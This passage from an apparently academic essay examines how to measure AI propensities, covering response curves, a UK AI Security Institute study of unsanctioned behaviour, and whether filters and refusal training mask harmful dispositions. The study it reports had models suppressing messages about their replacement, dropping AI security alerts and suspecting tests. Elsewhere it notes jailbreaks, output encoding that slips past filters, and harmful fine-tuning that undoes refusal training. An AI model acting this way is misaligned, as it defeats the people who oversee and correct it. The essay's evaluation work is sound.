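3. Decide how to measure each feature, before the test and without using the system's results.
4. Vary the features systematically, take repeated samples, and fit a curve to the results (or a surface, if there are several features).

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The success-rate curve might drop sharply after a certain number of steps, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer. An assessor who needs a single figure can take one from the curve, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds. For a tendency to give forbidden advice, the features would be incentives and cues, such as how urgent the user's need seems.

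The shape of the curve is also informative. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) fits curves to models' choices between cautious and risky actions and interprets a steep curve as high sensitivity to context. A curve that lies higher or lower across the whole range indicates a stable bias towards risk or caution. Similarly, a model may be harmless until an incentive appears, or it may be slightly more harmful than other models in every situation.

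The hypothesis in the second step is the weakest part of the procedure. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter for language models, but argue that early thermometer makers relied on false theories of heat and still made progress, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. In the meantime, a curve that leaves out an important feature averages over it, just as a score does.

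Their objection is convincing against a benchmark of items chosen for convenience, but less so against a weighted proportion with stated conditions and weights. Such a proportion is a definite quantity and close to what Manley and Wasserman mean by a disposition. The two sides disagree partly about which quantity to call a disposition, and an assessor can report both.

### Item response theory

Many researchers have tried to improve on simple scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for tests of people. These models infer the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on ability θ and difficulty *b*:

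> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1, and to 88% if ability is higher by 2.

A curve of failure rate against difficulty resembles the function that Voudouris and colleagues ask for, but they object that difficulty is itself usually estimated from the results. A question counts as difficult because many systems failed it, so its difficulty can't explain why they failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty score for different reasons, and a tester can't use the score to work out how to write a third question that is equally hard. The scores also change when researchers add or remove systems, although Voudouris and colleagues hold that a system's disposition doesn't depend on which other systems are in the test. If a question is too dangerous to ask, there are no results from which to estimate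 its difficulty.

Voudouris and colleagues' criticism applies only to models that infer difficulty from performance data alone. Researchers studying human memory, by contrast, use theory to predict which distractions will make a list harder to recall, then use the statistical model to measure by how much. One extension of item response theory, the Linear Logistic Test Model, can also make predictions for new kinds of question.

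### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of the kind needed here. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They studied "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own initiative in ways people would disapprove of.

Researchers tested 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, a model that sorted messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the model. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI system. Each workplace had its own written description of the behaviour to look for, and GPT-5 judged whether that behaviour had occurred.

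The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They called six strategic because these affect whether the unsanctioned behaviour would help a model achieve a goal. They describe this classification as a judgement call.

| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gave the model a goal | Among the largest |
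| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims conflicted with the model's goal | Among the largest |
| Threat | Whether people planned to replace or restrict an AI system | Direction less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person would review the model's actions | Seldom large, direction inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the behaviour would achieve its purpose | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Who could supposedly read the model's reasoning | Direction less consistent |
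| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction about misalignment | Whether the prompt told the model to avoid unwanted actions | Among the largest |
| Instruction about independence | Whether the prompt told the model to act alone or consult people | Among the largest |
| Instruction about reasoning | How the prompt told the model to think about the task | Not among the largest |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the environment contained | Differed between companies |
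| Date | The date on which the scenario took place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning label | The label that marked the model's reasoning | Very small |

In total, they collected 628,653 samples and fitted a logistic regression:

> P(unsanctioned behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂))

Here *b* is the baseline for one model in one environment, and each *c* is one factor's contribution, which depends on that factor's value. The design of the experiment sets the factors' values, unlike the difficulty in a typical item response model, and only the sizes of their contributions are estimated from the results.

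### Odds ratios

The regression expresses each effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 33% means odds of about 0.5, so going from 20% to 33% gives an odds ratio of about 2. Raising the sum in the regression's exponent by *c* multiplies the odds by e^*c*, so a contribution of 0.69 roughly doubles them.

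Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, a rate of 33% to 50%, and a rate of 96% to 98%. For rare behaviour, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% seems much more significant than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four points. The odds ratios for these two rises are about 5.2 and 1.2.

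### Why the study compared rates

Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on how the rate changes, because a single rate usually fits several explanations. For example, a model that resists shutdown in a test scenario may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easily manipulated that a carefully designed scenario could lead it to do almost anything. Running the same scenario with and without a threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations.

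A low rate can be as ambiguous as a high one. If a newly trained model interferes with its shutdown less often than older models, it may be less inclined to preserve itself, or merely less inclined to interfere with any procedure people set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to threats that don't resemble a shutdown. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing how often the model interferes when doing so would save it and when it would not affect its survival.

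### Guarding against circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically showed no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. This can bias comparisons, much as building a test from an old model's failures does. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they chose their adjustments to produce misbehaviour with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

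To reduce the problem, the researchers tried each modification on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and looked for a rise in the average rate. Some bias may remain, because they deliberately sampled certain conditions more often, including a goal conflict in 75% of cases, and the modifications may suit those conditions best. They consider this a minor limitation. Testing the modifications this way also doesn't make the environments realistic, because the researchers still adjusted them to produce misbehaviour.

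### What the study found

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. To calculate the strategic share, the researchers measured how much the strategic factors improved the regression's fit when added first and when added after the others, then took the average as a percentage of the total improvement. For example, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 units if they come first and 50 if they come second. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55%. Most models had a share between 30% and 70%. For six of the 23 models, there was too little evidence to estimate it.

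Where goal instructions and goal conflicts had a large effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. This consistency suggests a general tendency rather than a peculiarity of one model or scenario. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything had little effect on how often it occurred, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences. However, the clues about whether it would work were often subtler than the clues about threats and conflicts, and the models may not have detected them.

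The researchers found no clear trend in the overall importance of strategic factors as models became more capable. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on one environment. In it, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

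The regression also fits the data imperfectly. To see how well any formula could fit, the researchers took 30 samples from each of a number of conditions. A fuller regression, which included features specific to each environment, captured on average about half of the variation that the conditions could explain. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. The regression assumes each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. The researchers tested a few exceptions and found none significant, but did not look further. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they suspected a test, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the results to ordinary use.

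The study's raw rates would be poor estimates of a weighted proportion. About 21% of all samples showed unsanctioned behaviour, but the researchers sampled some models, environments and factor values far more than others. GPT-5's overall rate was 9%, and every case came from one environment, in which the model had to summarise security decisions and often failed to flag an incorrect one. Its rate there was 30%, so if each environment had equal weight, GPT-5's overall rate would be under 3%. Järviniemi and colleagues say that no choice of sampling distribution is canonical.

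### Propensities that can be too strong or too weak

In an ordinary logistic curve, more of a quality either always raises the chance of success or always lowers it. That suits abilities, but for many propensities too much is as bad as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a two-sided curve, in which the chance of success falls when a propensity is either too strong or too weak.

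They give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, $15. A system that is too averse to risk will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will try for the $500. The system makes the best choice only if its risk aversion lies within a band, which in this example runs from −3 to 1. The probability of success is:

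> P(success) = *A* × σ(*a′*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a′*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ(*x*) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−*x*). One logistic function falls towards zero when the propensity is too weak, and the other when it is too strong. The steepness *a′* equals *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *a* is a basic steepness and *r* is half the width of the band, so narrower bands have steeper sides. The factor *A* = 1/σ(*a′r*)² makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band.

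With *a* set to 1, the example gives a probability of 1 at θ = −1, about 0.54 at the upper limit of θ = 1, and about 0.17 at θ = 2. If the upper limit is infinite, a high θ never lowers the probability, and the formula becomes the usual curve for an ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking or avoiding company, and giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about (ultracrepidarianism). For each, they wrote a scale from −3 to 3 and had GPT-4.1 use it to estimate the band for every question. This meets Voudouris and colleagues' requirement that the bands not come from the results of the systems under test, but the bands still depend on another model's judgement.

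Twelve models answered about 250 multiple-choice questions per propensity, both with system prompts that pushed them to each level from −3 to 3 and without such a prompt. The researchers then found the value of θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In most cases, this value closely followed the prompted level, with a correlation of at least 0.9. One exception was Nvidia's Nemotron, which had a correlation of only 0.12 on the scale for seeking company.

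### Predictions on held-out tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict answers to other questions. They used 360 questions about short texts. Half couldn't be answered from the text, and a model had to identify which ones. They trained classifiers on ratings of each question for 18 abilities to predict whether a model would respond correctly, then added the ratings for propensities.

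They measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70, depending on how the system prompt had pushed the models.

A harder test used six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity. When the classifiers trained on five benchmarks and predicted results on the sixth, adding propensities raised accuracy by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of 12 models. When the training and test questions came from the same mixture of all six, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

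The gains are small, though larger on unfamiliar tasks, where prediction is more useful. The classifiers received the ratings of the questions, not the θ measured for each model. The experiments therefore show that the ratings contain useful information, but they do not directly test whether a propensity measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another.

None of the four propensities is a tendency to produce harmful output. The two-sided curve would suit a test of appropriate caution, in which a model should refuse a request for a poison recipe but tell a parent which cleaning products are poisonous. A one-sided curve is probably enough for the poison recipe alone, because extra caution would not make a model more likely to provide the recipe.

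### A battery of 28 propensities

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this work to 28 propensities, including several with a clearer connection to harm, such as the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The battery, released in October 2026, contains a written scale for each propensity and 8,376 multiple-choice questions generated by GPT-4o. Many of the questions are set in areas such as cybersecurity and financial advice, where an automated decision could do serious damage.

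GPT-5.1 then estimated the band for each question without seeing the band GPT-4o had intended. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. A difference of one level at each end is considerable on a seven-level scale. Agreement also shows only that the questions are consistent with the scales, since GPT-4o had generated the questions from the same scales.

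Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so each question is meant to detect either too much or too little of a propensity, but not both. An assessor has to combine the two kinds of question to locate a system on the scale. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities, and they say its quality will become clear only when researchers use it to predict behaviour.

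### Predicting beyond the tested range

A curve can help explain behaviour, because it shows which changes in the situation raise the rate. Researchers can also use it to predict the rate in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose a system completes 80% of simulated cyberattacks with two steps, 67% with three, 50% with four and 33% with five. The odds of success halve with each added step. If this continues, the success rate for ten steps will be about 1.5%.

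Voudouris and colleagues hope to use such predictions in place of tests that would be too dangerous to run. Engineers estimate a material's strength from its behaviour under safe loads, and an assessor might likewise use harmless tasks to predict performance on dangerous ones. This works only if both kinds of task share the features that determine difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues call finding such features the main scientific challenge.

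The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. The success rate falls by about 16 percentage points per step, so a straight line fits the four results above almost as well, but that line reaches zero before eight steps. A developer may need to know whether a system can complete a ten-step attack occasionally or never, and the tests with up to five steps can't show which.

### Calculating a proportion from a curve

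Once the assessor has a set of weights, they can use the curve to find the elicitation probabilities for the weighted proportion. Suppose a model gives harmful output at a baseline rate of 0.001, an excuse from the user multiplies the odds by 4, and a suggestion that nobody is monitoring the system multiplies them by 3. With both, the odds are 12 times the baseline.

| Condition | Rate from the curve | Weight in Service 1 | Weight in Service 2 |
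|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0010 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| No monitoring | 0.0030 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Excuse | 0.0040 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.0119 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Weighted proportion** | | **0.0022** | **0.0083** |

The assessor can therefore estimate the rate for a new service without new tests if the curve holds there and someone knows the weights. The assessor cannot work out the curve from the proportion alone, because many different curves give a proportion of 0.0022.

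A curve without weights cannot replace an estimate of total harm in use. Odds ratios alone are even less informative, because they leave out the baseline. Doubling the odds adds about one harmful output per million if the baseline is one in a million, but about 9,800 per million if it is 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues took their baselines from environments they had adjusted to produce misbehaviour, so even accurate odds ratios from their study would not show how much harm to expect in ordinary use.

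Errors in the curve also carry over to the proportion. Suppose the excuse and the lack of monitoring reinforce each other, so that the true rate with both is 0.10 instead of 0.0119. The weighted proportion for Service 2 is then about 0.061, seven times the estimate. Before relying on a calculated proportion, an assessor should test the most heavily weighted combinations directly and compare the results with the curve.

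## Whether masked and finkish cases must be counted

A model may write working instructions for a poison, and a filter may delete them before the user sees them. An assessor could count that condition as harmless, leave it out of the set, or score what the model wrote before filtering. This choice can change the weighted proportion by a factor of 20 for the same model and requests.

Philosophers disagree about similar cases of masks, which only block a disposition's manifestation, and finks, which remove or install the disposition. If a safeguard only masks a model's disposition to produce harmful output, a low rate of harmful output doesn't show that the disposition is gone.

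### Masks and finks among AI safeguards

An output filter is the safeguard that most resembles a mask, because the model would write the same text with the filter off. Whether it is a mask depends on what counts as the manifestation of the disposition. If the manifestation is the model's writing of harmful text, the filter acts too late to mask it, much as a closed box may hide a broken glass without having protected it. The filter is a mask only if the manifestation is the delivery of that text to a user.

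Some filters inspect the request instead of the answer. If such a filter blocks a request, the model never receives it, so the triggering condition doesn't occur. This is closer to catching a glass before it hits the floor than to padding it.

Unlike padding, which surrounds a glass before anything strikes it, a filter intervenes only when something suspicious appears. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* considers a sorcerer who will cast a spell to cancel the shock if a certain glass ever falls. The spell can't mask the glass's fragility before a fall, because the sorcerer hasn't cast it yet, but Turyn argues that the sorcerer's presence can. By the same reasoning, a filter that is switched on masks a model's disposition before anyone sends a harmful request.

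Refusal training is harder to classify. It might be a mask inside the model, if the model retains the information needed to make poisons and the training only adds a tendency to decline. However, nobody can remove the training like padding from a glass and recover the original model. Training changes the parameters, so it may have removed the disposition, as toughening a glass with heat removes much of its fragility.

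Other safeguards change which model answers, for example by passing risky requests to a second, more cautious model. The service would give a harmful answer to a question about a poison if the first model handled it, but the question itself causes the service to switch models. This resembles a fink, because the trigger removes what would have produced the response. The resemblance holds only for the service as a whole, because the first model doesn't change, and anyone who obtains its parameters can still get the harmful answer from it.

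Suspending a user's account after a risky request is a weaker match because it changes neither the model nor what the service would do for other people, and the suspended user may open another account. The suspension may also come after the first harmful answer, but it can still interrupt a process that needs many answers, as Lewis's circuit-breaker interrupts an electrocution.

Finks can also install dispositions, as when Martin's device makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. A model that refuses a request at first and agrees to it after 50 messages arguably always had a disposition to agree after a conversation like this one, because its parameters stay the same throughout and the earlier messages are part of its input. If so, the conversation did not install that disposition, though it may seem to have done so.

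Further training during a test is closer to a finkish case, because it changes the model's parameters. If an assessor trains a model on harmful examples and the model then gives harmful answers, the training may have created the tendency the test was supposed to measure. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a fink responds to the trigger, and a request for a poison recipe doesn't normally start a round of training.

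A model's recognition that it is being tested may act as another kind of mask, present during testing but absent in ordinary use.

### Three ways to count filtered conditions

Assistant A had a weighted proportion of 0.00327 by share of use, without a filter. Suppose the company adds a filter that stops 95% of harmful outputs. The filter is on in 80% of conditions, spread evenly over the types of request, and works equally well on each type. If the assessor counts blocked outputs as harmless, the weighted proportion is:

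> 0.00327 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.00327 × 0.24 ≈ 0.0008

Here 0.20 is the share of conditions without the filter, and 0.05 is the share of harmful outputs that get past it. The assessor gets A's original rate, about 0.0033, either by leaving out all the conditions with the filter on or by counting what A would have produced without the filter.

| Treatment of filtered conditions | Filter on in 80% of conditions | Filter always on |
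|---|---|---|
| Count blocked outputs as harmless | 0.0008 | 0.00016 |
| Leave out all conditions with the filter on | 0.0033 | No conditions left |
| Count what the model would have produced without the filter | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

An assessor who wants to exclude filtered conditions has to exclude all of them, including those in which the filter blocked nothing. Dropping only the blocked outputs would remove 0.25% of the results and leave the proportion at about 0.0008.

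Leaving out filtered conditions gives the same figure as ignoring the filter only because the filter is on equally often for each type of request. If the 20% of conditions without the filter were all ordinary requests, leaving out the rest would give 0.0001, which is less than the 0.00018 from counting blocked outputs as harmless. If the unfiltered conditions instead included every adversarial request and otherwise only ordinary ones, the figure would rise to 0.015. An assessor who leaves out filtered conditions may therefore be measuring mainly where the company chose to switch the filter off.

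How filtered conditions are treated can also reverse a comparison. Assistant B's weighted proportion was 0.0041 without a filter. If B's company always runs an equally good filter, B delivers harmful output in about 0.0002 of conditions, compared with 0.0008 for A. B is then the safer service, even though A is the slightly safer model.

To find out what a model would have produced without an output filter, an assessor can often save each answer before the filter inspects it. In a long conversation, a blocked answer changes what the user writes next, so the assessor has to run the conversation again with the filter off. A filter on requests also requires a second run, because the model never answered the blocked requests.

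### Reasons to count blocked outputs as harmless

People use a service with its safeguards in place. In a million requests, A would deliver about 785 harmful outputs with its filter on 80% of the time, compared with 3,270 without the filter. Predicting harm to users requires the lower figure. Using it also credits the company for adding the filter, whereas a figure for the bare model would be the same however good the filter was.

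Manley and Wasserman's analysis gives a philosophical argument for the same treatment, because requiring a response in a "suitable proportion" of cases allows for some failures. In a passage that Turyn quotes, they say that the cases include masked and finkish ones, and that it makes no difference whether any of these is actual. On this account, conditions in which a filter is active count among the cases. Blocked outputs lower the proportion, but not necessarily below the threshold for having the disposition.

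Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* gives another reason to take surroundings into account. He says that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He suggests either making the environment part of the stimulus or ascribing the disposition to the object and its environment together. If an assessor treats a filter as part of the environment in either of these ways, A's disposition to deliver harmful output really is weaker when the filter is on.

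Hájek says the glass protected by Lewis's sorcerer is still fragile, but denies that it is "disposed to break when struck". An assessor could similarly call a filtered model dangerous while denying that it is disposed to deliver harmful output when asked.

### Reasons to count what the filter blocked

Most people would say that packing a glass doesn't make it less fragile. If blocked outputs count as harmless, a company can reduce A's figure from 0.0033 to 0.00016 by switching the filter on everywhere, and restore it by switching the filter off. It makes sense to call this a change in the service, but less sense to call it a change in the model, whose parameters stay the same.

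The difference matters in practice because filters fail, and companies sometimes remove them. An attacker may persuade the model to write its answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognise. A business customer may have permission to use the model unfiltered. Someone may steal or download the parameters and run the model elsewhere. In these cases, 0.0033 is a much better guide to what the model will do than 0.00016, although the new users may also send different requests.

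Turyn, like Voudouris and colleagues, distinguishes the glass from the combination of glass and packaging, and adds that the packaging masks a disposition of the glass, not of the combination. This distinction resolves much of the conflict over filters. If the assessor is testing the whole service, the filter is part of the system and masks nothing, so blocked outputs count as harmless. If only the model is being tested, the assessor should count what it wrote before the filter acted. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret has reason to report both figures, because users interact with the service, but anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without the filter.

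An assessor who leaves out filtered conditions measures neither the service nor, in general, the model. When the assessor can't see the text before filtering, leaving them out is a reasonable substitute, provided the company switches the filter off in a random sample of conditions.

### Telling a mask from a chance failure

A model can give a harmless answer even when nothing has blocked a harmful one. Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but *might* not display it when triggered. A fragile glass, for example, may survive a blow by chance, or because the blow lands on a small strong spot.

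Finks are rare and rather contrived, but Hájek thinks minkish dispositions are everywhere and that most fragile glasses have them. These dispositions are a problem for both the simple analysis and Lewis's repaired one. Lewis requires that the blow and the structure of the glass *would* together cause it to break. If the glass survives the blow by luck, nothing has caused it to break, but it was still fragile.

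Dispositions of language models are normally minkish, meaning that they might not show in a given test even when nothing masks them. This is because the software samples tokens at random, and because a small change in wording can prevent a harmful answer, just as a fragile glass can survive a blow to its one strong spot. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a disposition to give harmful answers, and also weak evidence that the disposition is masked.

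Turyn notes that a proportion can't distinguish a mask from a chance failure. Suppose one model writes a harmful answer every time and a filter stops 95% of them, while another model has no filter and writes a harmful answer 5% of the time. Both deliver harmful output at a rate of 0.05. Turyn doesn't regard this as an error by Manley and Wasserman, who set out to define dispositions and not masks. He offers a separate analysis of masks, which in slightly simplified wording runs:

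> At time *t*, *M* masks *x*'s disposition to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if (1) *M* is present at *t*; (2) if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept the property underlying the disposition, *x* would give *r* less with *M* than without it; and (3) *M* helps to cause that reduction.

"Less" can mean in a smaller proportion of cases or to a smaller degree. If a glass would break in 50% of falls without bubble wrap and in 20% with it, the bubble wrap is a mask. It is also a mask if the glass would be damaged just as often but would chip instead of shattering. A filter that removes the quantities from a poison recipe could be a mask of this second kind. An assessor who grades every answer as either harmful or harmless might miss its effect.

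The requirement that *x* keep the underlying property excludes finks. The comparison with and without *M* excludes things that never had the disposition, such as a rubber ball, which doesn't break with or without bubble wrap. For a language model, the assessor can make this comparison by running the same requests with the filter on and off. If a model lacks information about poisons, it will produce no working recipes in either case, so the filter isn't masking a disposition to produce them.

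Turyn argues that a mask is still a mask on occasions when it fails to stop the response. Suppose two glasses are wrapped in identical bubble wrap, in identical circumstances, and each has a 50% chance of breaking if dropped. Someone drops both, and only one breaks. If only successful protection counted, the wrap would be a mask in one case and not in the other, and nobody could tell which before the drop. A filter that lets through 5% of harmful outputs is therefore still a mask when it misses one.

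### A mask in every condition

Manley and Wasserman can call a padded glass fragile because it has no padding in many other falls, but their account has trouble if a mask is present in every condition. Suppose two models run behind a filter that is always on and blocks everything harmful. Without the filter, one of them would explain any poison, while the other knows no chemistry. Both have a weighted proportion of zero, even though the models obviously differ.

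The assessor can restore the difference by adding conditions with the filter off. The analysis allows this even if the company never switches the filter off, because it covers possible cases as well as actual ones. But weights based on use would be zero for these conditions, so the assessor has to choose their weight another way. For Assistant A, whose filter is 95% effective, a weight of 1% gives a proportion of about 0.00019, and a weight of 50% gives about 0.0017. The analysis therefore still works when a filter is always on, but only if someone decides how much the unfiltered conditions matter. Reporting a separate figure for the unfiltered model avoids that decision.

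A mask that nothing could remove would be a more serious problem. Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, discuss the theory that something is possible if and only if some object has a disposition for it to happen. They point out that the theory doesn't rule out masks that are both perfect and necessary. An object with such a mask would have a disposition that could never manifest. Measuring the disposition by the proportion of possible situations in which it manifests would miss it, because that proportion would be zero over any set of situations. No software filter is necessary in this sense, since someone could always run the model without it.

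Refusal training is a more realistic difficulty. Its effects are part of the model's parameters, so they are present in every condition in which the model can be tested, and removing them would produce a different model. If refusal training is a mask, a proportion based on the trained model alone will always understate the disposition. Whether it can be a mask depends on whether something inside a thing can mask that thing's own dispositions, which philosophers dispute.

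### Whether a thing can mask its own dispositions

Philosophers call a mask or fink intrinsic if it belongs to the thing that has the disposition. *Superficial Dispositionalism* (Ashwell, 2010) gives the example of a poisonous berry with a skin that people can't digest. The skin keeps the poison from harming anyone who swallows the berry whole. If the berry is nevertheless disposed to poison people who eat it, the skin is an intrinsic mask, because it is part of the berry.

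Choi denies that there are any intrinsic masks or finks. On his view, if something inside an object would prevent a response, the object doesn't have a disposition to give that response in those conditions. He uses this to distinguish dispositions from other properties, such as shapes. If a triangular object contained a device that turned it into a square whenever someone started to count its corners, it would still be a triangle before the counting began. But if a glass contained a device that toughened it whenever something struck it, Choi would say that the glass was not fragile in the first place. Handfield adapts the same distinction in *Unfinkable dispositions*.

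Choi prefers to explain many apparent cases of internal interference as chance failures. In an example Turyn describes, a football player named Randy drops the ball on the way to the end zone. Choi says that Randy has a disposition to score with a certain probability and failed this time, rather than that something inside him interfered with his ability to score. Turyn officially takes no side on intrinsic masks and accepts Choi's explanation of this case, but he adds that drunkenness seems to be an internal state that really interferes with a person's capacities.

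Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, reach a conclusion similar to Choi's by asking what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", given that people sometimes get sums wrong. Some philosophers answer that the person is disposed to add correctly and that finks or masks explain the mistakes. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of the interfering factors are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. They argue that someone with such limitations is not disposed to follow the rule, and they extend the point to intrinsic finks and masks in general.

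Randolph Clarke and Anthony Everett, like Ashwell, accept intrinsic cases. Everett argues for intrinsic masks, finks and mimics, and uses them against Choi's way of distinguishing dispositions from other properties. Ashwell argues that anyone who believes in masks and finks at all should accept intrinsic ones. She thinks the same conclusion follows from the common view that dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic.

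Choi's best argument may be that intrinsic finks would be absurd in some cases and that there is no clear, relevant difference between those cases and the plausible ones. If someone could call a steel bar fragile and say its strength masks the fragility, the word "fragile" would be useless. Kittle, in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), replies that two features of dispositional properties can together explain when intrinsic finks are possible. If that is right, we need not reject them all.

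Suppose a model gives poison recipes in 60% of answers before refusal training and in 0.1% afterwards. Someone then trains it briefly on harmful examples, and the rate rises to 55%. Choi's view implies that the refusal-trained model had only a slight disposition to give recipes, and that the last round of training created a stronger one. If intrinsic masks are possible, the strong disposition may have been there throughout, and the last round may have uncovered it. The possibility of intrinsic masks doesn't show that this happened, because a philosopher can accept the berry as a case of masking and still think that refusal training works more like toughening glass.

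Both sides can accept all three percentages, so the dispute affects which claims a developer may make, not any prediction about this model. On Choi's view, a developer can truthfully say that refusal training removed most of the disposition, even if an hour of further training would bring it back. An assessor who accepts that statement should still report how little training it takes to restore the disposition.

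### Whether refusal training removes a disposition or hides it

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière argues that current alignment methods give language models only shallow dispositions. He mainly criticises preference training, in which people or other models compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the better ones.

One possibility is that the training doesn't remove unwanted capacities and only makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. Millière cites evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens of answers to sensitive requests. He also cites experiments in which further training on a few malicious examples, or even on harmless ones, brought harmful behaviour back. This supports a comparison with the berry, since the knowledge seems to remain beneath a thin protective layer. Angell and colleagues' method also supports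 it, because adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity makes refusals less likely without changing the model's parameters.

However, the ease of reversing a change does not prove that the original disposition was there all along. A manufacturer can turn toughened glass back into ordinary glass by reheating it and cooling it slowly, but few people would say that toughening had only hidden the glass's fragility. There would be a stronger case for calling a disposition hidden if evidence showed that the mechanism for producing harmful answers stays intact and a separate mechanism stops it. The evidence about the opening fragments suggests this for some models but does not establish it for all of them.

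The other reason, which Millière considers more important, is that training reinforces responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned not to explain bombs will probably refuse to explain missiles too. But it may still comply when a request creates a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of his examples, a student practising for a school debate asks the model to argue for discriminating against people with red hair.

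In this second kind of shallowness, refusal training has left a disposition unchanged rather than hidden it. The model displays the disposition when it complies with the student's request, and an assessor can detect it by including such requests among the elicitation conditions. Assistant A would be an example if refusal training had reduced its rate to 0.0001 for ordinary requests but left it at 0.30 for adversarial ones.

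Millière thinks people resist similar manipulation better than models do because they can stop to weigh the conflicting norms. He did not think models that write out their reasoning had solved the problem. DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In one test using the most effective jailbreaks, 28% of attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones. He considers deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers, a promising method. It reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in o1.

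Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that preference training substantially alters a model's parameters, internal representations and behavioural dispositions. "Shallow" should therefore not be taken to mean that training changes only appearances. Zare considers it important which features of a situation the training signal tracks and how the resulting dispositions carry over to new situations. Training can produce robust and valuable habits, but it can also reward a model for responding to signs that someone is evaluating it.

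Zare uses Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. The two may act the same way. Similarly, a model may refuse a request because of a stable internal representation of the relevant value, a narrow refusal mechanism, or a cue that it associates with tests, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Zare proposes temporarily disturbing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its responses recover afterward. The experiment should include a second model that behaves the same in ordinary tests but learned to do so in another way. If both recover equally well, the experiment hasn't distinguished them.

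Refusal training usually seems to leave much of a model's capability to produce harmful output in place, but it also seems to reduce the model's propensity to produce it, at least for requests like those used in training. If the system under test is the trained model with its current parameters, an assessor calculating a weighted proportion should therefore count its refusals as harmless.

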